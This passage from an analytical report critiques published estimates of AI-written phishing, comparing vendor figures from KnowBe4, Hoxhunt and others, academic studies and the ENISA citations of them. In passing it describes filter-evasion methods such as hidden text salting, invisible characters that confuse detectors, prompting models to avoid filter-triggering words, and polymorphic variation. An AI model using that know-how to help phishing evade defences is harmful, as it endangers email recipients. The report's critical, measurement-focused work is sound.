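Mimecast leaves out most of what a reader would need to interpret the 10%, including the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate. It could have estimated the false-positive rate from the eleven months of its sample that predate ChatGPT, as Hao and colleagues did with their early months, but it does not describe any such correction. It also says it used "current and historical emails" to build the classifier. If the human-written set included recent emails, a few of them may have been LLM-written, and the classifier would have learned to label similar emails as human-written.

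The 10% figure is the highest of 39 monthly readings. For a reading of 10% from 2,000 emails, random sampling alone creates a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. The highest reading in a series tends to be one that chance pushed up, so the typical share late in the period was probably a little lower.

The larger obstacle is that the sample mixes benign and malicious mail. Suppose that 200 of a month's 2,000 emails were malicious and the classifier flagged 200 emails. The flagged emails could be the 200 malicious ones, or they could all be benign messages that office workers had tidied up with ChatGPT, so the share of malicious mail written with LLMs could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

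Mimecast examined malicious mail separately, using emails that its customers' employees had reported. It identified the most common topics, such as tax and banking, and the most common words in LLM-written messages, but did not publish the share of the reported emails that were LLM-written. It found many stock phrases such as "I hope this message finds you well", and took them as further confirmation that attackers were using LLMs. This argument is close to circular, because the classifier had learned from synthetic emails that probably contained many such phrases, so it would tend to flag emails that contained them. The only indicator Mimecast listed for one fraudulent email was the greeting "Hello!", which people were using long before 2022.

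The Mimecast and Barracuda results are consistent with each other. If most of Mimecast's sample is ordinary business mail, the 10% peak could occur whether LLMs wrote half of the spam or very little of it, so the result is better evidence about business mail than about malicious mail.

### What recent phishing consists of

Neither study shows what kind of emails detectors would have to classify in a phishing-only archive. Park and colleagues give the best description of one. They obtained 3,792,557 emails that people and organisations had reported to APWG between June 2025 and June 2026. After they removed exact duplicates and incomplete messages, such as those with no body, 2,898,398 remained for analysis.

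The study used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to sort each email by its pretext, the action it requested and the organisation it impersonated, but did not investigate who or what wrote the emails. To check the annotations, two security researchers labelled 1,000 emails by hand, and GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 against their labels on all three tasks. Authorship can't be checked this way, because people who agree that an email is a fake invoice still can't reliably tell from reading it whether a model wrote it.

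| Pretext | Share of the 2.9 million emails |
|---|---|
| Promotion or product offer | 21.3% |
| Invoice or payment | 16.2% |
| Account security or credentials | 12.9% |
| Romance | 11.9% |
| Reward or prize | 9.9% |
| Health | 6.0% |
| Too little content to tell | 5.3% |
| Technical support | 3.9% |
| External business proposal | 2.9% |
| Internal request from a boss or colleague | 0.2% |
| Other pretexts | 9.4% |

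The pretext closest to BEC, a request from a supposed boss or colleague, accounts for 6,499 emails, or 0.2% of the archive, whereas BEC made up about half of all phishing in KnowBe4's figures. Part of this gap comes from classification, since some analysts would count a fake supplier's invoice as BEC, while Park and colleagues would count it as an invoice lure. But much of it must come from the difference between the scams people report to APWG and the company mail KnowBe4 filters.

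The table also shows that the 14% figure for BEC would contribute little to an estimate for this archive. Applied to the internal requests, it would attribute about 900 of the 2.9 million emails to LLMs. The 51% figure for spam may be more relevant than it first appears, because the largest category here, promotions, covers product offers, discounts and gambling advertisements, some of which Barracuda might well classify as spam. Even so, the figure cannot be applied to the account-security lures, which most resemble credential phishing and make up an eighth of the archive.

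APWG's archive is no easier to label consistently. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a panel of LLM judges classed 65.6% of a sample of 6,000 APWG emails as spear phishing, meaning phishing aimed at a particular person or organisation. Two human coders agreed with the judges on 99% of the 200 emails they checked. Yet fewer than one in ten of the spear-phishing emails counted as personalised, so the researchers' definition of spear phishing evidently did not require much personal detail. The share of spear phishing written with LLMs would therefore mean something different under a stricter definition.

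### How much text there is to examine

Some emails in Park and colleagues' archive contain almost nothing for a detector to score. The text of 153,483 emails (the 5.3% in the table) has no recognisable pretext, and many of these contain only a generic instruction to visit a website. Park and colleagues counted them as phishing because at least four scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks links against many security products, had flagged the link.

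In other emails the attacker puts the lure in an attachment. Of the 188,821 emails with images, 35,498 have no pretext in the message text. Of the 138,992 with PDF files, 38,902 have a pretext only in the PDF, and 109,766 have a request only in the PDF. Some of those messages contain only the recipient's name, with a subject line about a double charge and a fake PayPal invoice attached. If the three groups don't overlap, about 228,000 emails, or 8% of the archive, have no pretext in the message text.

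For a detector, 8% is close to a minimum. An annotator can recognise an invoice lure from one sentence about a double charge, but a detector needs far more text to judge authorship. Extortion emails, which threaten to release compromising recordings, have the longest text of any pretext. Half of them exceed 2,272 characters, or roughly 400 words, but they make up only 0.7% of the archive. Delivery notices have the shortest text. A study limited to emails long enough for a detector would therefore over-represent some pretexts and nearly exclude others.

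Analysts could also extract and score the text in images and PDFs. That would recover many of the invoice lures, since 73.2% of the PDFs are fake invoices or payment notices. But a fake invoice is mostly amounts, dates, a company name and a telephone number, with few sentences for a detector to score, and an attacker can reuse the same layout for years.

Hidden text can also make a lure look human-written. Park and colleagues show a message with a button that appears to read "Download SSA Document", but the attacker has inserted invisible digits between the letters. A probability-based detector reading the raw text would rate the broken words as very improbable and might count them as human writing.

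Removing exact duplicates leaves much of the problem with reused templates unsolved. Park and colleagues removed emails with identical contents but did not group variants into campaigns, because they wanted to measure what people receive. One cryptocurrency wallet address appears in 465 different extortion emails, and some extortion subject lines differ only in whether they use a comma or an exclamation mark.

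An email may also be only the first step of the fraud. In 13.6% of the archived emails, the sender asks the victim to make contact by phone or through a messaging service such as WhatsApp. The persuasion then happens in a conversation with a person or a cloned voice, which email archives don't record.

### Old collections and unlabelled new ones

Park and colleagues cannot publish the APWG emails because of a data-sharing agreement, so outside researchers can't run detectors on the same archive. Most use public collections instead, which have serious weaknesses.

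Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, searched for research on phishing detection, narrowed 562 papers to 100 and read those in full. The vast majority relied on the same eight datasets. Seven of these are in English and consist mostly of emails collected before 2010. The eighth, the Nazario collection, runs to 2025, and Park and colleagues used it for their historical comparison. Many of the datasets also label spam as phishing. One example that Pajola and colleagues reproduce, from a dataset that researchers still use, is a 2005 email offering a holiday package and a Pentium PC.

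Pajola and colleagues found that filters built to separate phishing from legitimate mail performed almost perfectly when trained and tested on a single old dataset. The filters did worse on other datasets, and much worse on 16,616 new emails in three languages that the team generated with an LLM. Studies of whether phishing emails were written by people or LLMs face a related problem, because the emails that people certainly wrote don't resemble the phishing of 2026, and recent emails may not have been written by people.

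Several teams have responded by generating new datasets with LLMs. For *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had language models rewrite real emails into 23,100 variants, labelled as phishing, spam or legitimate, and systematically varied the emails' length and names. They built the collection to test whether models can recognise phishing, but an analyst could also use it to measure how the sensitivity of an authorship detector changes with length. The variants resemble the emails of some attackers, who also use models to rework real messages.

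Synthetic emails can't be used to measure prevalence directly, because the researchers decided how many to make. They may also contaminate later measurements. Pajola and colleagues found that some papers mix several datasets and add synthetic emails, that few release their code, and that many cite a copy on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, instead of the original source. Someone who runs a detector on such a copy could find LLM-written phishing that a university research group added.

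## Figures from security vendors' products

Most published figures on AI in phishing come from companies that sell email filters or security training and count what their own products record. Their mail is more recent than the mail in Barracuda's archive, and they can examine links, attachments and login pages as well as text. But they rarely publish error rates, and some do not say how they recognise AI use.

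### KnowBe4's 74% to 86%

KnowBe4 takes its figures from its filtering products, chiefly Defend, which customers add on top of Microsoft's built-in protection or a secure email gateway. In its March 2025 report, KnowBe4 found "some use of AI" in 73.8% of the phishing emails it analysed from 2024. It reported 82.6% for 15 September 2024 to 14 February 2025 and called this a 53.5% increase on the year before, which would put the earlier share at about 54%. In April 2026 it reported 85.8% for the previous six months.

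KnowBe4 does not state its method in either report. It does not name a detector or provide a list of signs, a sample size or an error rate, so nobody outside the company can check or correct the percentages.

KnowBe4 has, however, published two different figures for the 2024 share. Its 2025 report gave 73.8%, and its 2026 report gave 79.9% without mentioning the earlier figure. This revision of 6.1 points is larger than the 4.1-point rise KnowBe4 reported from 2024 to 2025 (79.9% to 84%). Comparing the 73.8% in the old report with the 84% in the new one shows growth of about ten points, but more than half of that comes from the revision. KnowBe4 may have revised the figure because it improved its tools, widened its definition or switched from counting emails to counting attacks.

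The definition is wide. KnowBe4's list of attackers' techniques for AI-driven personalisation includes addressing the recipient by name and matching the email to a company's brand, which criminals did with mail-merge software long before ChatGPT. In a question-and-answer section of the 2026 report, KnowBe4 addressed the narrower question of whether people or LLMs now write malicious emails. It answered that attackers use a blend of both, but gave no share. As evidence, it cited the growth of the average phishing email from 497 characters in 2022 to 1,011. But KnowBe4's average for the winter of 2024–25 was 1,058 characters, so emails had stopped getting longer while the reported AI share kept rising.

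KnowBe4's analysts have published better evidence about individual campaigns. Jalal, Ravichandhiran and Dalela (2026), in *What AI Can’t Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email*, show an extortion email containing the line "Here is the message formatted and divided into sections:", which a chatbot evidently wrote to introduce its answer. In a Walmart reward scam, they found a hidden conversation about a lunch order, with messages spaced seven or eight minutes apart and the recipient's full address repeated 15 times. The hidden conversation is probably text salting, so it is weak evidence of how the visible lure was written.

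Other signs on Jalal and colleagues' list are weaker. One link carried 19 style properties, including two that control page breaks in print, and they attribute this to a model's tendency to write technically complete code. But Chrome adds the same print properties to formatted text copied from a web page, so an attacker who pasted the email together by hand could have introduced them too.

Jalal and colleagues do not say how many emails contain such traces, or that the 86% figure is based on them. Most attackers presumably delete leftover chatbot lines, so KnowBe4 must be counting much more common signs to reach 86%.

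A broad definition can also include AI-built login pages. Jalal and colleagues describe a fake Microsoft 365 page that an attacker built with Base44, a service that makes websites from a text prompt. KnowBe4 promotes its newest report, *2026 Phishing Threat Trends Report, Vol. 8*, by saying that AI platforms have become a place to host phishing.

### Polymorphic campaigns as evidence of AI

KnowBe4 links its AI figures to polymorphic campaigns, which vary the emails slightly so that a filter can't block every copy by matching one. In its 2025 report, KnowBe4 found AI in 90.9% of polymorphic emails and 73.8% of all phishing. Its press release, KnowBe4 (2025), went further and described polymorphic tactics in general as using "AI-generated variations".

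The subject lines KnowBe4 gives as examples, such as "United Health Care #az0vw#k8dpj" and "Delta Airlines--#h2yii#gcpb", do not need AI. A few lines of code can add ten random letters and digits to a subject line, enough for more than three quadrillion versions, so an attacker would have no reason to pay for a language model to do it. The changes KnowBe4 saw most often were to the logo, link destination and sender domain, and a script can make those too.

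KnowBe4's numbers allow a rough estimate of how closely its AI label follows polymorphism, but the estimate depends on how common polymorphic emails were in 2024, and the 2025 report gives two different figures. In the text, KnowBe4 reported polymorphic features in 76.4% of phishing attacks. In a chart, it gave monthly shares of emails that ranged from 42.2% in April to 74.3% in December and averaged 57%. The text and the chart must count different things, because no month in the chart reached 76.4%.

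If 76.4% of phishing emails were polymorphic and 90.9% of those used AI, then polymorphic emails that used AI made up 69.4% of all phishing (0.764 × 0.909). The remaining 4.4 points of the overall 73.8% would have to come from the 23.6% of emails that weren't polymorphic.

| Polymorphic share of 2024 phishing | AI share among polymorphic emails | Implied AI share among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 76.4% (text) | 90.9% | 18% |
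| 57% (average of the chart) | 90.9% | 51% |

On the first row's numbers, KnowBe4 was about five times as likely to find AI in an email that varied as in one that did not. Criminals who use AI may be more inclined to vary their emails. But the same pattern would appear if KnowBe4 treated variation as a sign of AI, and then the 90.9% would partly result from how it identifies AI. Nothing the company has published rules this out.

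The polymorphic share and the AI share have also diverged. KnowBe4 presented its polymorphic share of 67.3% for early 2026 as a rise from the 2024 average, but it is down from the 74.3% charted for December 2024. If polymorphism were a good proxy for AI use, the AI share should have fallen over the same period.

### Egress on short emails

In 2023 Egress, which then owned Defend and was later bought by KnowBe4, reported that AI-text detectors were of little use on phishing. This is another reason to doubt that such a detector produced KnowBe4's percentages. According to BetaNews' *Most AI detectors can't tell if a phishing email was written by a bot*, Egress noted that detectors often need at least 250 characters. In its data, 44.9% of phishing emails were shorter than that and another 26.5% were shorter than 500. It concluded that detectors would work unreliably or not at all on the combined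 71.4%.

Egress's figure is a share of emails, but BetaNews reported it as nearly three-quarters of detectors failing, which is a different claim. The finding is based on the emails' length, and BetaNews doesn't describe Egress running detectors on the emails and counting mistakes. The 250-character minimum is a rule of thumb for the tools of 2023.

Emails have become longer since then, which helps detectors, but perhaps less than one would expect from the average length. If every email in Egress's data had doubled in length, the 44.9% that were under 250 characters would still be under 500, too short for a reliable verdict. A text detector could then label 86% of emails as AI-written only by counting many unreliable results.

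Jack Chapman, who led threat intelligence at Egress in 2023, now leads it at KnowBe4, so the company presumably knows about the problem. The most likely explanation is that KnowBe4 looks at something other than the text, or at the text along with much else, which would fit its phrase "some use of AI".

### Hoxhunt before and after December 2025

Hoxhunt's figures are based on emails that passed the filters and that employees then reported. Herlevi and Gellin (2025), in *Threat Intelligence Report 2025*, put the volume at more than 400,000 email threats a month.

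Many of the lures missing from these reports probably look like ordinary work. In Hoxhunt's simulated attacks, employees were most likely to fall for file shares, calendar invitations and requests from HR, and more likely to report unexpected messages, such as an internal email about a gift card. Hoxhunt would therefore undercount AI-written lures if attackers use models to make them look more routine.

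In *Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2025)*, Baker and Cartier (2025) analysed 386,000 malicious emails from 2024 that had reached inboxes and concluded that AI had written between 0.7% and 4.7% of them. The upper figure includes about 15,400 emails they were uncertain about, nearly six times the 2,700 or so they were confident about. They did not explain how they recognised AI-written emails or how they chose the 386,000. These must be a selection, since 2.5 million users reporting an average of 1.4 malicious emails each would have produced about 3.5 million.

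They thought that filters might be catching most AI-written phishing. Among their experienced users, reports of real threats grew by 28% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 3% in 2024. They suggested that ChatGPT had caused the surge before filters caught up, but ChatGPT was available for only a month of 2022, so it cannot have caused much of that year's growth.

In their 2026 report, Baker and Cartier listed the surface signs of AI that they had looked for in samples of reported emails from November, December and January. The signs included:

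- comments hidden in the HTML, such as "Main Content", that label the parts of the email
- highlighted boxes with a thick left border
- emojis in front of the action the reader should take
- buttons and boxes with rounded corners
- polished grammar and formal language

They found such signs in 4% of the November emails, 56% of the December emails and 40% of the January emails. The November figure was at the higher end of their earlier monthly results.

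The definition appears to have changed between the two annual reports. In the 2025 report, Baker and Cartier counted emails "written by AI", while in the 2026 report they counted emails with indicators of AI assistance, including indicators on the landing page. In *AI Phishing Attacks*, a Hoxhunt web page updated in November 2026, Cartier describes the older figure as covering emails "fully crafted" by AI and says that emails AI only improved are nearly impossible to track. The 4.7% for 2024 and the 56% for December 2025 are therefore poorly comparable. The change in definition does not explain the jump from November to December, because Baker and Cartier describe a single method for all three monthly samples.

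The signs can appear without AI, because web designers label sections of their code and email marketing tools produce rounded buttons and coloured boxes. An attacker who copied a commercial template could therefore be counted as an AI user. Baker and Cartier give no false-positive rate, but their November result sets a rough ceiling on it, since signs that appear in only 4% of all the emails cannot be common in human-written ones. That ceiling might not hold in December, when attackers send more decorated promotions. The largest group of AI-assisted emails, at 18.6%, offered free phones, car emergency kits or airline rewards. Still, seasonal decoration alone could hardly explain a rise to 56%.

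The criteria would also miss a plain-text BEC message that a model wrote, unless its grammar revealed this. They are better suited to finding templates that a model designed. A phishing kit is ready-made software that criminals buy to run attacks. If a developer used a model once to design a kit's template, every email that customers sent with it would carry the same marks. The December figure could therefore reflect a change in a few popular kits, even if most of the criminals sending the emails did nothing differently.

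The 14-fold surge in AI-generated phishing that Hoxhunt describes is a rise in its share of phishing emails, from 4% to 56%. If the number of other phishing emails had stayed the same, AI-assisted emails would have increased about 30-fold, from 4 to 122 for every 96 others, and total phishing in inboxes would have more than doubled. If attackers had instead replaced old templates with AI-assisted ones, the total could have stayed the same. Baker and Cartier do not publish monthly totals, which would help distinguish these cases.

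A third possibility is that more AI-assisted emails got past filters. Krishna Vishnubhotla of the security company Zimperium told SC Media for *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) that scammers can tell a model which words to avoid so that their emails don't trigger the usual filters. If attackers learned to do this in late 2025, Hoxhunt's share would have risen even if they sent no more AI-assisted emails than before.

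The share fell after December to 40% in January, which Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) calls a dip. Baker and Cartier, however, wrote that the trend had held steady into 2026 and that AI-generated campaigns made up around half of reported attacks. "Around half" may be the average of 56% and 40%, which is 48%.

Cartier's web page from November 2026 repeats that AI campaigns make up close to half of all reported attacks, citing the 2026 report. Further down, the page still describes AI-driven phishing as "a small percentage of threats" and traditional human-created phishing as dominant. These sentences look like text that Hoxhunt wrote for the 2024 data and never removed. An accompanying graphic dates the 4.7% to 2025, though the emails are from 2024. Cartier cites no monthly figure later than December 2025, so the page does not show what the share was when Hoxhunt updated it.

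The share may not have stayed high, since an earlier surge in Hoxhunt's data did not last. Herlevi and Gellin report that QR codes went from appearing in almost no malicious emails to appearing in more than 20% in October 2023. By the first half of 2025 they appeared in under 2%, partly because filters had improved and partly because attackers had moved the codes into attachments.

### How one campaign can move the percentage

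A jump like Hoxhunt's can also come from counting emails when a few campaigns are very large. Suppose 40 of a month's 1,000 phishing campaigns are AI-written, or 4%. If one AI-written campaign sends 6,000 emails and every other campaign sends 5, about 56% of the emails are AI-written.

| | Campaigns | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 960 | 4,800 |
| AI-written, ordinary size | 39 | 195 |
| AI-written, very large | 1 | 6,000 |
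| **AI share** | **4%** | **56%** |

If the large campaign had also sent 5 emails, the AI share would have been 4% whether counted by email or by campaign. If the campaign shrank to 3,000 emails the following month, the share by email would fall to 40%, while the share by campaign would still be 4%. The example reproduces Hoxhunt's three monthly figures without any change in the number of criminals using AI.

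Real campaigns vary this much in size. One of Tektite Vulture's 461 campaigns sent 8,037 emails in a single day, according to KnowBe4, while the other 460 averaged about 44 emails each.

This is only one possible reason for Hoxhunt's jump, and some evidence counts against it. Some of the AI-assisted emails impersonated banks, suppliers or HR departments, while others offered free gifts. No theme accounted for more than a fifth of them, so a single campaign is unlikely to have produced them all. Several security chiefs also told Hoxhunt that they had received large numbers of a new kind of AI phishing email over the holidays. A handful of large campaigns, or one kit with many templates, would fit those facts better. Baker and Cartier could test the idea by publishing the share of campaigns as well as the share of emails, or by saying whether they removed duplicates before drawing their samples.

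Even if the small November sample contained only 100 emails, of which 4 showed signs of AI, random sampling would still put the true share between about 1% and 10%. This range assumes that the emails were independent, but emails from the same campaign are not.

### VIPRE, Verizon and Huntress

VIPRE, another email-security company, reported in 2024 that 40% of the BEC emails it had detected were AI-generated. This figure is now mostly of historical interest, but it is one of the few from vendors that covers the same kind of fraud as a study with a published method. Hao and colleagues' figure of 14% for Barracuda's BEC emails is a lower bound, so the two figures could be consistent if their detector caught only about a third of the LLM-written ones, which would be a low rate but not an absurd one for very short messages. Differences in the two companies' customers and in how they label an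 email as BEC could also account for some of the gap.

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2025 edition included data from a partner company showing that AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled over two years, while phishing's share of breaches had held steady. AI-written emails may work no better than the ones they replaced. Alternatively, filters might have stopped the additional AI-written emails, or other kinds of breach might have grown as fast as phishing. We can't tell which explanation is right from the share of breaches, particularly since the email data and the breach data describe different organisations. Verizon and Anthropic have also jointly analysed attackers' use of AI, which is a different kind of evidence.

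More recent figures on break-ins look less steady. Jalal and colleagues cite an incident-response report by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, in which phishing overtook software vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2026 as the most common way into victims' systems. AI did not necessarily cause this rise, since attackers were also adopting new ways to get around two-step login.

One of those techniques is device-code phishing, in which the victim types a code into a genuine login page and so unknowingly gives the attacker's device access to the account. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that Huntress, a company that watches its customers' systems for intrusions, saw 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. Huntress found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents, and inferred that the attackers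 were using generative AI.

The strength of that inference depends on how the lures differed and who sent them. A random string in the subject line is enough to make every copy unique, and separate criminals writing their own emails would rarely produce identical text. If a single group sent hundreds of lures with different wording, each natural and suited to its recipient, a language model would be by far the most likely explanation. Even then, Huntress would have shown that this group used AI, but not what share of all phishing is written with it.

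### The figures side by side

| Source and period | Mail or incidents | What counted as AI use | How the company judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4, 2024 | Phishing emails seen by Defend | Some use of AI | Not stated | 73.8% (79.9% in the 2026 report) |
| KnowBe4, Sept 2024–Feb 2025 | Phishing emails seen by Defend | Some use of AI | Not stated | 82.6% |
| KnowBe4, six months before April 2026 | Phishing attacks seen by its filtering products | AI in some form | Not stated | 85.8% |
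| Baker and Cartier, 2024 | 386,000 emails that passed filters | Written by AI | Not stated | 0.7–4.7% |
| Baker and Cartier, Jan–Nov 2025 | Samples of emails that passed filters and that employees reported | AI assistance in the email or landing page | Visible signs in text, layout and code | Under 5% each month |
| Baker and Cartier, Dec 2025 | As above | As above | As above | 56% |
| Baker and Cartier, Jan 2026 | As above | As above | As above | 40% |
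| VIPRE, 2024 | BEC emails it detected | AI-generated | Its own classification | 40% |
| Verizon, 2025 report | Malicious emails in a partner's data | AI-generated text | The partner's classification | Doubled in two years |
| Huntress, 2026 | Hundreds of incidents | Generative AI | No two lures identical | No share given |

KnowBe4's latest six months overlap with Hoxhunt's three monthly samples, which allows a rough test of whether the companies are measuring the same thing. If the AI share was 4% in October and November, 56% in December and 40% in each of the next three months, the six-month average would be about 31%. KnowBe4 reported 85.8% for roughly that period and 84% for 2025 as a whole, so its share barely moved while Hoxhunt's rose 14-fold. KnowBe4 was already finding AI in most phishing when Hoxhunt's analysts could see signs of it in fewer than one email in twenty, and KnowBe4's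 measure was too broad to register the change in December.

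## Commercial interests and how figures spread

Most companies that publish figures on AI in phishing, including KnowBe4, Hoxhunt and Barracuda, sell protection against phishing. A customer who believes that most phishing now involves AI has a reason to replace an old filter, retrain staff or buy an AI-based defence.

Vendors use threat reports partly as advertising. *Key Takeaways From KnowBe4's Phishing Threat Trends Report* (Sweeney, 2025) describes KnowBe4's 2025 report as gated, which normally means that readers must give their contact details to download it. Microsoft also sells email security, and its annual *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025) credits a team that chooses which metrics to publish and checks that the messages around them align with "Microsoft's perspectives".

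A vendor can produce a striking figure without inventing data, because its analysts can choose the definition, period and comparison after seeing the results, and nobody outside has the emails to try a different choice. For the hypothetical mailbox in the first section, a company could truthfully report that attackers used AI in 70% of phishing emails, which would make a better headline than the equally true statement that a model fully wrote 8% of them.

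Hoxhunt's research on click rates shows how much the comparison matters. It sent simulated phishing to its customers' employees, some written by AI and some by an expert human team, and recorded how many people fell for each. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* gives the results:

| | March 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
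|---|---|---|---|
| Fell for AI-written lures | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Fell for human-written lures | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |
| AI compared with human | 31% less effective | 10% less effective | 23.8% more effective |

Hoxhunt described this as a 55% improvement for AI, the distance from 31% below the human team to 23.8% above it. But AI-written lures fooled slightly fewer people in 2025 than in 2023, while the human team's lures lost almost half their effect. Hoxhunt reasonably defends the relative measure by arguing that AI lures had to improve to keep fooling employees who were getting better at spotting phishing. It also published the full study without requiring registration. Still, everyone tested had been through Hoxhunt's own training, and Hoxhunt concluded that organisations should switch to the kind of training it sells.

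### How 82.6% of one company's emails became 80% of the world's scams

In March 2025 KnowBe4 announced that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed "exhibited some use of AI". The figure covers five months of email from one company's product and is based on a loose definition of AI use. People who repeated the claim changed it in several ways.

Security Magazine's headline, *82% of all phishing emails utilized AI*, left out the word "analyzed", although the article kept it. Cyber Daily's *AI-powered phishing attacks rose sharply in the last 6 months* (2025) reported that the emails "contain AI-generated elements", a more specific claim than KnowBe4's. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an academic survey of 44 studies on LLM-written phishing, then cited KnowBe4 for the statement that 82% of phishing emails "incorporate LLMs into phishing campaigns". KnowBe4's announcement referred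 to AI, which also includes image generators, voice cloning and older kinds of machine learning, but a researcher who cites the survey may never see that wording.

The figure probably also reached a competitor's report. According to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026), the software company Kaseya cited "industry research" showing that 83% of phishing emails use AI content in some way. ITPro doesn't name the research, but 82.6% rounds to 83%. Kaseya also cited a 40% share for BEC, matching VIPRE's 2024 figure. If VIPRE was the source, this wording became weaker, from "AI-generated" to using generative AI "in some capacity", and Kaseya used a 2024 figure to describe 2025.

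The most influential repetition came from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) wrote that reportedly over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 were "using AI to some extent", citing KnowBe4's report in a footnote. This is close to the original, but the sentence begins by mentioning LLMs writing more convincing emails, so a reader may take the 80% as the share of phishing emails written with LLMs.

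The executive summary of the same report goes much further, putting AI-supported phishing campaigns at more than 80% of "observed social engineering activity worldwide", again with "reportedly" but without a footnote. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access, and it includes phone calls, text messages and fake web pages as well as email. The summary widens the claim from emails to campaigns, from phishing to all social engineering, and from one company's customers to the world.

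The change is large. If 82.6% of phishing emails involved AI, those emails could make up 80% of all social engineering only if phishing emails were at least 97% of it. Otherwise AI-supported phishing through other channels would have to make up the difference, and KnowBe4 had not measured that. Microsoft's data suggest that email's share is far lower. Its Defender Experts team reported in 2025 that phishing accounted for 35% of the ways into customers' systems and ClickFix for 47%. ClickFix tricks people into pasting a malicious command into their own computer, often from a fake pop-up, though some ClickFix attacks begin with an email.

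The summary's version is the one that spread. ENISA repeated it on a public-awareness page. CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across Europe* dropped "reportedly", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* presented the figure as ENISA's own claim. On 17 October 2025, KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* (2025) quoted the sentence as a warning from ENISA without mentioning that the figure came from KnowBe4. The post ended by inviting readers to a demonstration of a KnowBe4 product. A reader could easily mistake ENISA's figure for independent confirmation of KnowBe4's.

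According to ENISA's *Cyber Threats*, the agency's annual report aims to be "industry and vendor agnostic" and uses footnotes to validate its statements. Here the footnote gives the number's source, but KnowBe4 never published a method that ENISA could have checked.

ENISA has had trouble with references more generally. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* reports that researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found broken and apparently AI-invented links in two ENISA reports from late 2025. In one of them, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. ENISA accepted responsibility and said it had allowed AI to make minor editorial revisions. It edited the references in its threat report in December 2025 and January 2026, but the January version still contains the sentence about social engineering worldwide. Checking links would not have exposed that problem,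 because the KnowBe4 footnote leads to a real report that contains a real figure.

### Where 54% against 12% comes from

Another popular statistic, from an experiment with 101 people, is that AI-written phishing gets 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly split them into four groups of about 25, emailed each person and recorded who clicked the link.

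| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A spam email the researchers had received, edited until email programs stopped blocking it | 12% |
| Human experts | One offer of a research collaboration, written for students and researchers and sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI | A separate email for each person, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a profile that GPT-4o compiled from the web | 54% |
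| AI with human help | As above, with a person stepping in where needed | 56% |

Phishing emails from the AI and from human experts both got 54%, against 12% for the control group, so the same table could be used to show the advantage of expert human phishing. The comparison with the control group mostly shows that an email suited to its recipients works better than a generic one, whoever writes it.

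The groups were also small, so the 12% represents about three people and the 54% about thirteen or fourteen. With so few people, the true ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14, compared with the headline ratio of 4.5. The participants were mostly students and university staff who had just told the researchers what they worked on, so neither rate is a good guide to what would happen in an ordinary office.

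The experiment gives a better reason to worry about cost. An expert can write one good email for 25 students, but that email would not suit thousands of people with different jobs and interests, while a model can write a new one for each of them. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, a journal version of the study by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, estimates that automation could increase profits by up to 50 times in large campaigns. The estimate comes from an economic model, and nobody has measured the increase among real criminals.

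Microsoft reported that AI-automated phishing emails had achieved 54% click-through rates, compared with 12% for "standard attempts". It did not mention the underlying study's human experts or number of participants. The sentence has no reference, but a few lines later a note on the 50-fold profit claim cites the preprint by Heiding and colleagues. The numbers match, so both claims almost certainly come from there. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft describes screening five billion emails a day, so a reader could easily assume that the click rates came from its own data. A summary leaflet from Microsoft puts the 54% beside a statistic about 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts.

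Heiding and colleagues had already made Microsoft's comparison in their abstract, which says that AI did 350% better than the control group and gives the human experts' result in the same sentence. Microsoft left out the experts' result. PC Gamer then credited Microsoft in an article headlined "People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones", although the experiment found identical rates for fully automated emails and those written by human experts.

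According to ITPro, Kaseya found the 83% share unsurprising given the 54% click rate. But how often people click on AI-written emails doesn't show how many such emails there are. The experiment's click rates, 54% for AI-written emails and 12% for the others, could be the same whether AI wrote 5% of phishing emails or 80%.

How well AI-written phishing works may still affect how common it becomes, because criminals copy what makes money. Microsoft predicts that higher returns will attract attackers "who aren't yet using AI". But if the experiment is right, attackers who already write persuasive emails for small groups would gain little from switching to AI.

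### The withdrawn ransomware paper

A university's name on a paper does not guarantee that its figures are sound. In April 2025, the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of about 2,800 ransomware incidents, in which malicious software locks a victim's files until they pay, to attackers who used AI. The title page listed two of the four authors at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

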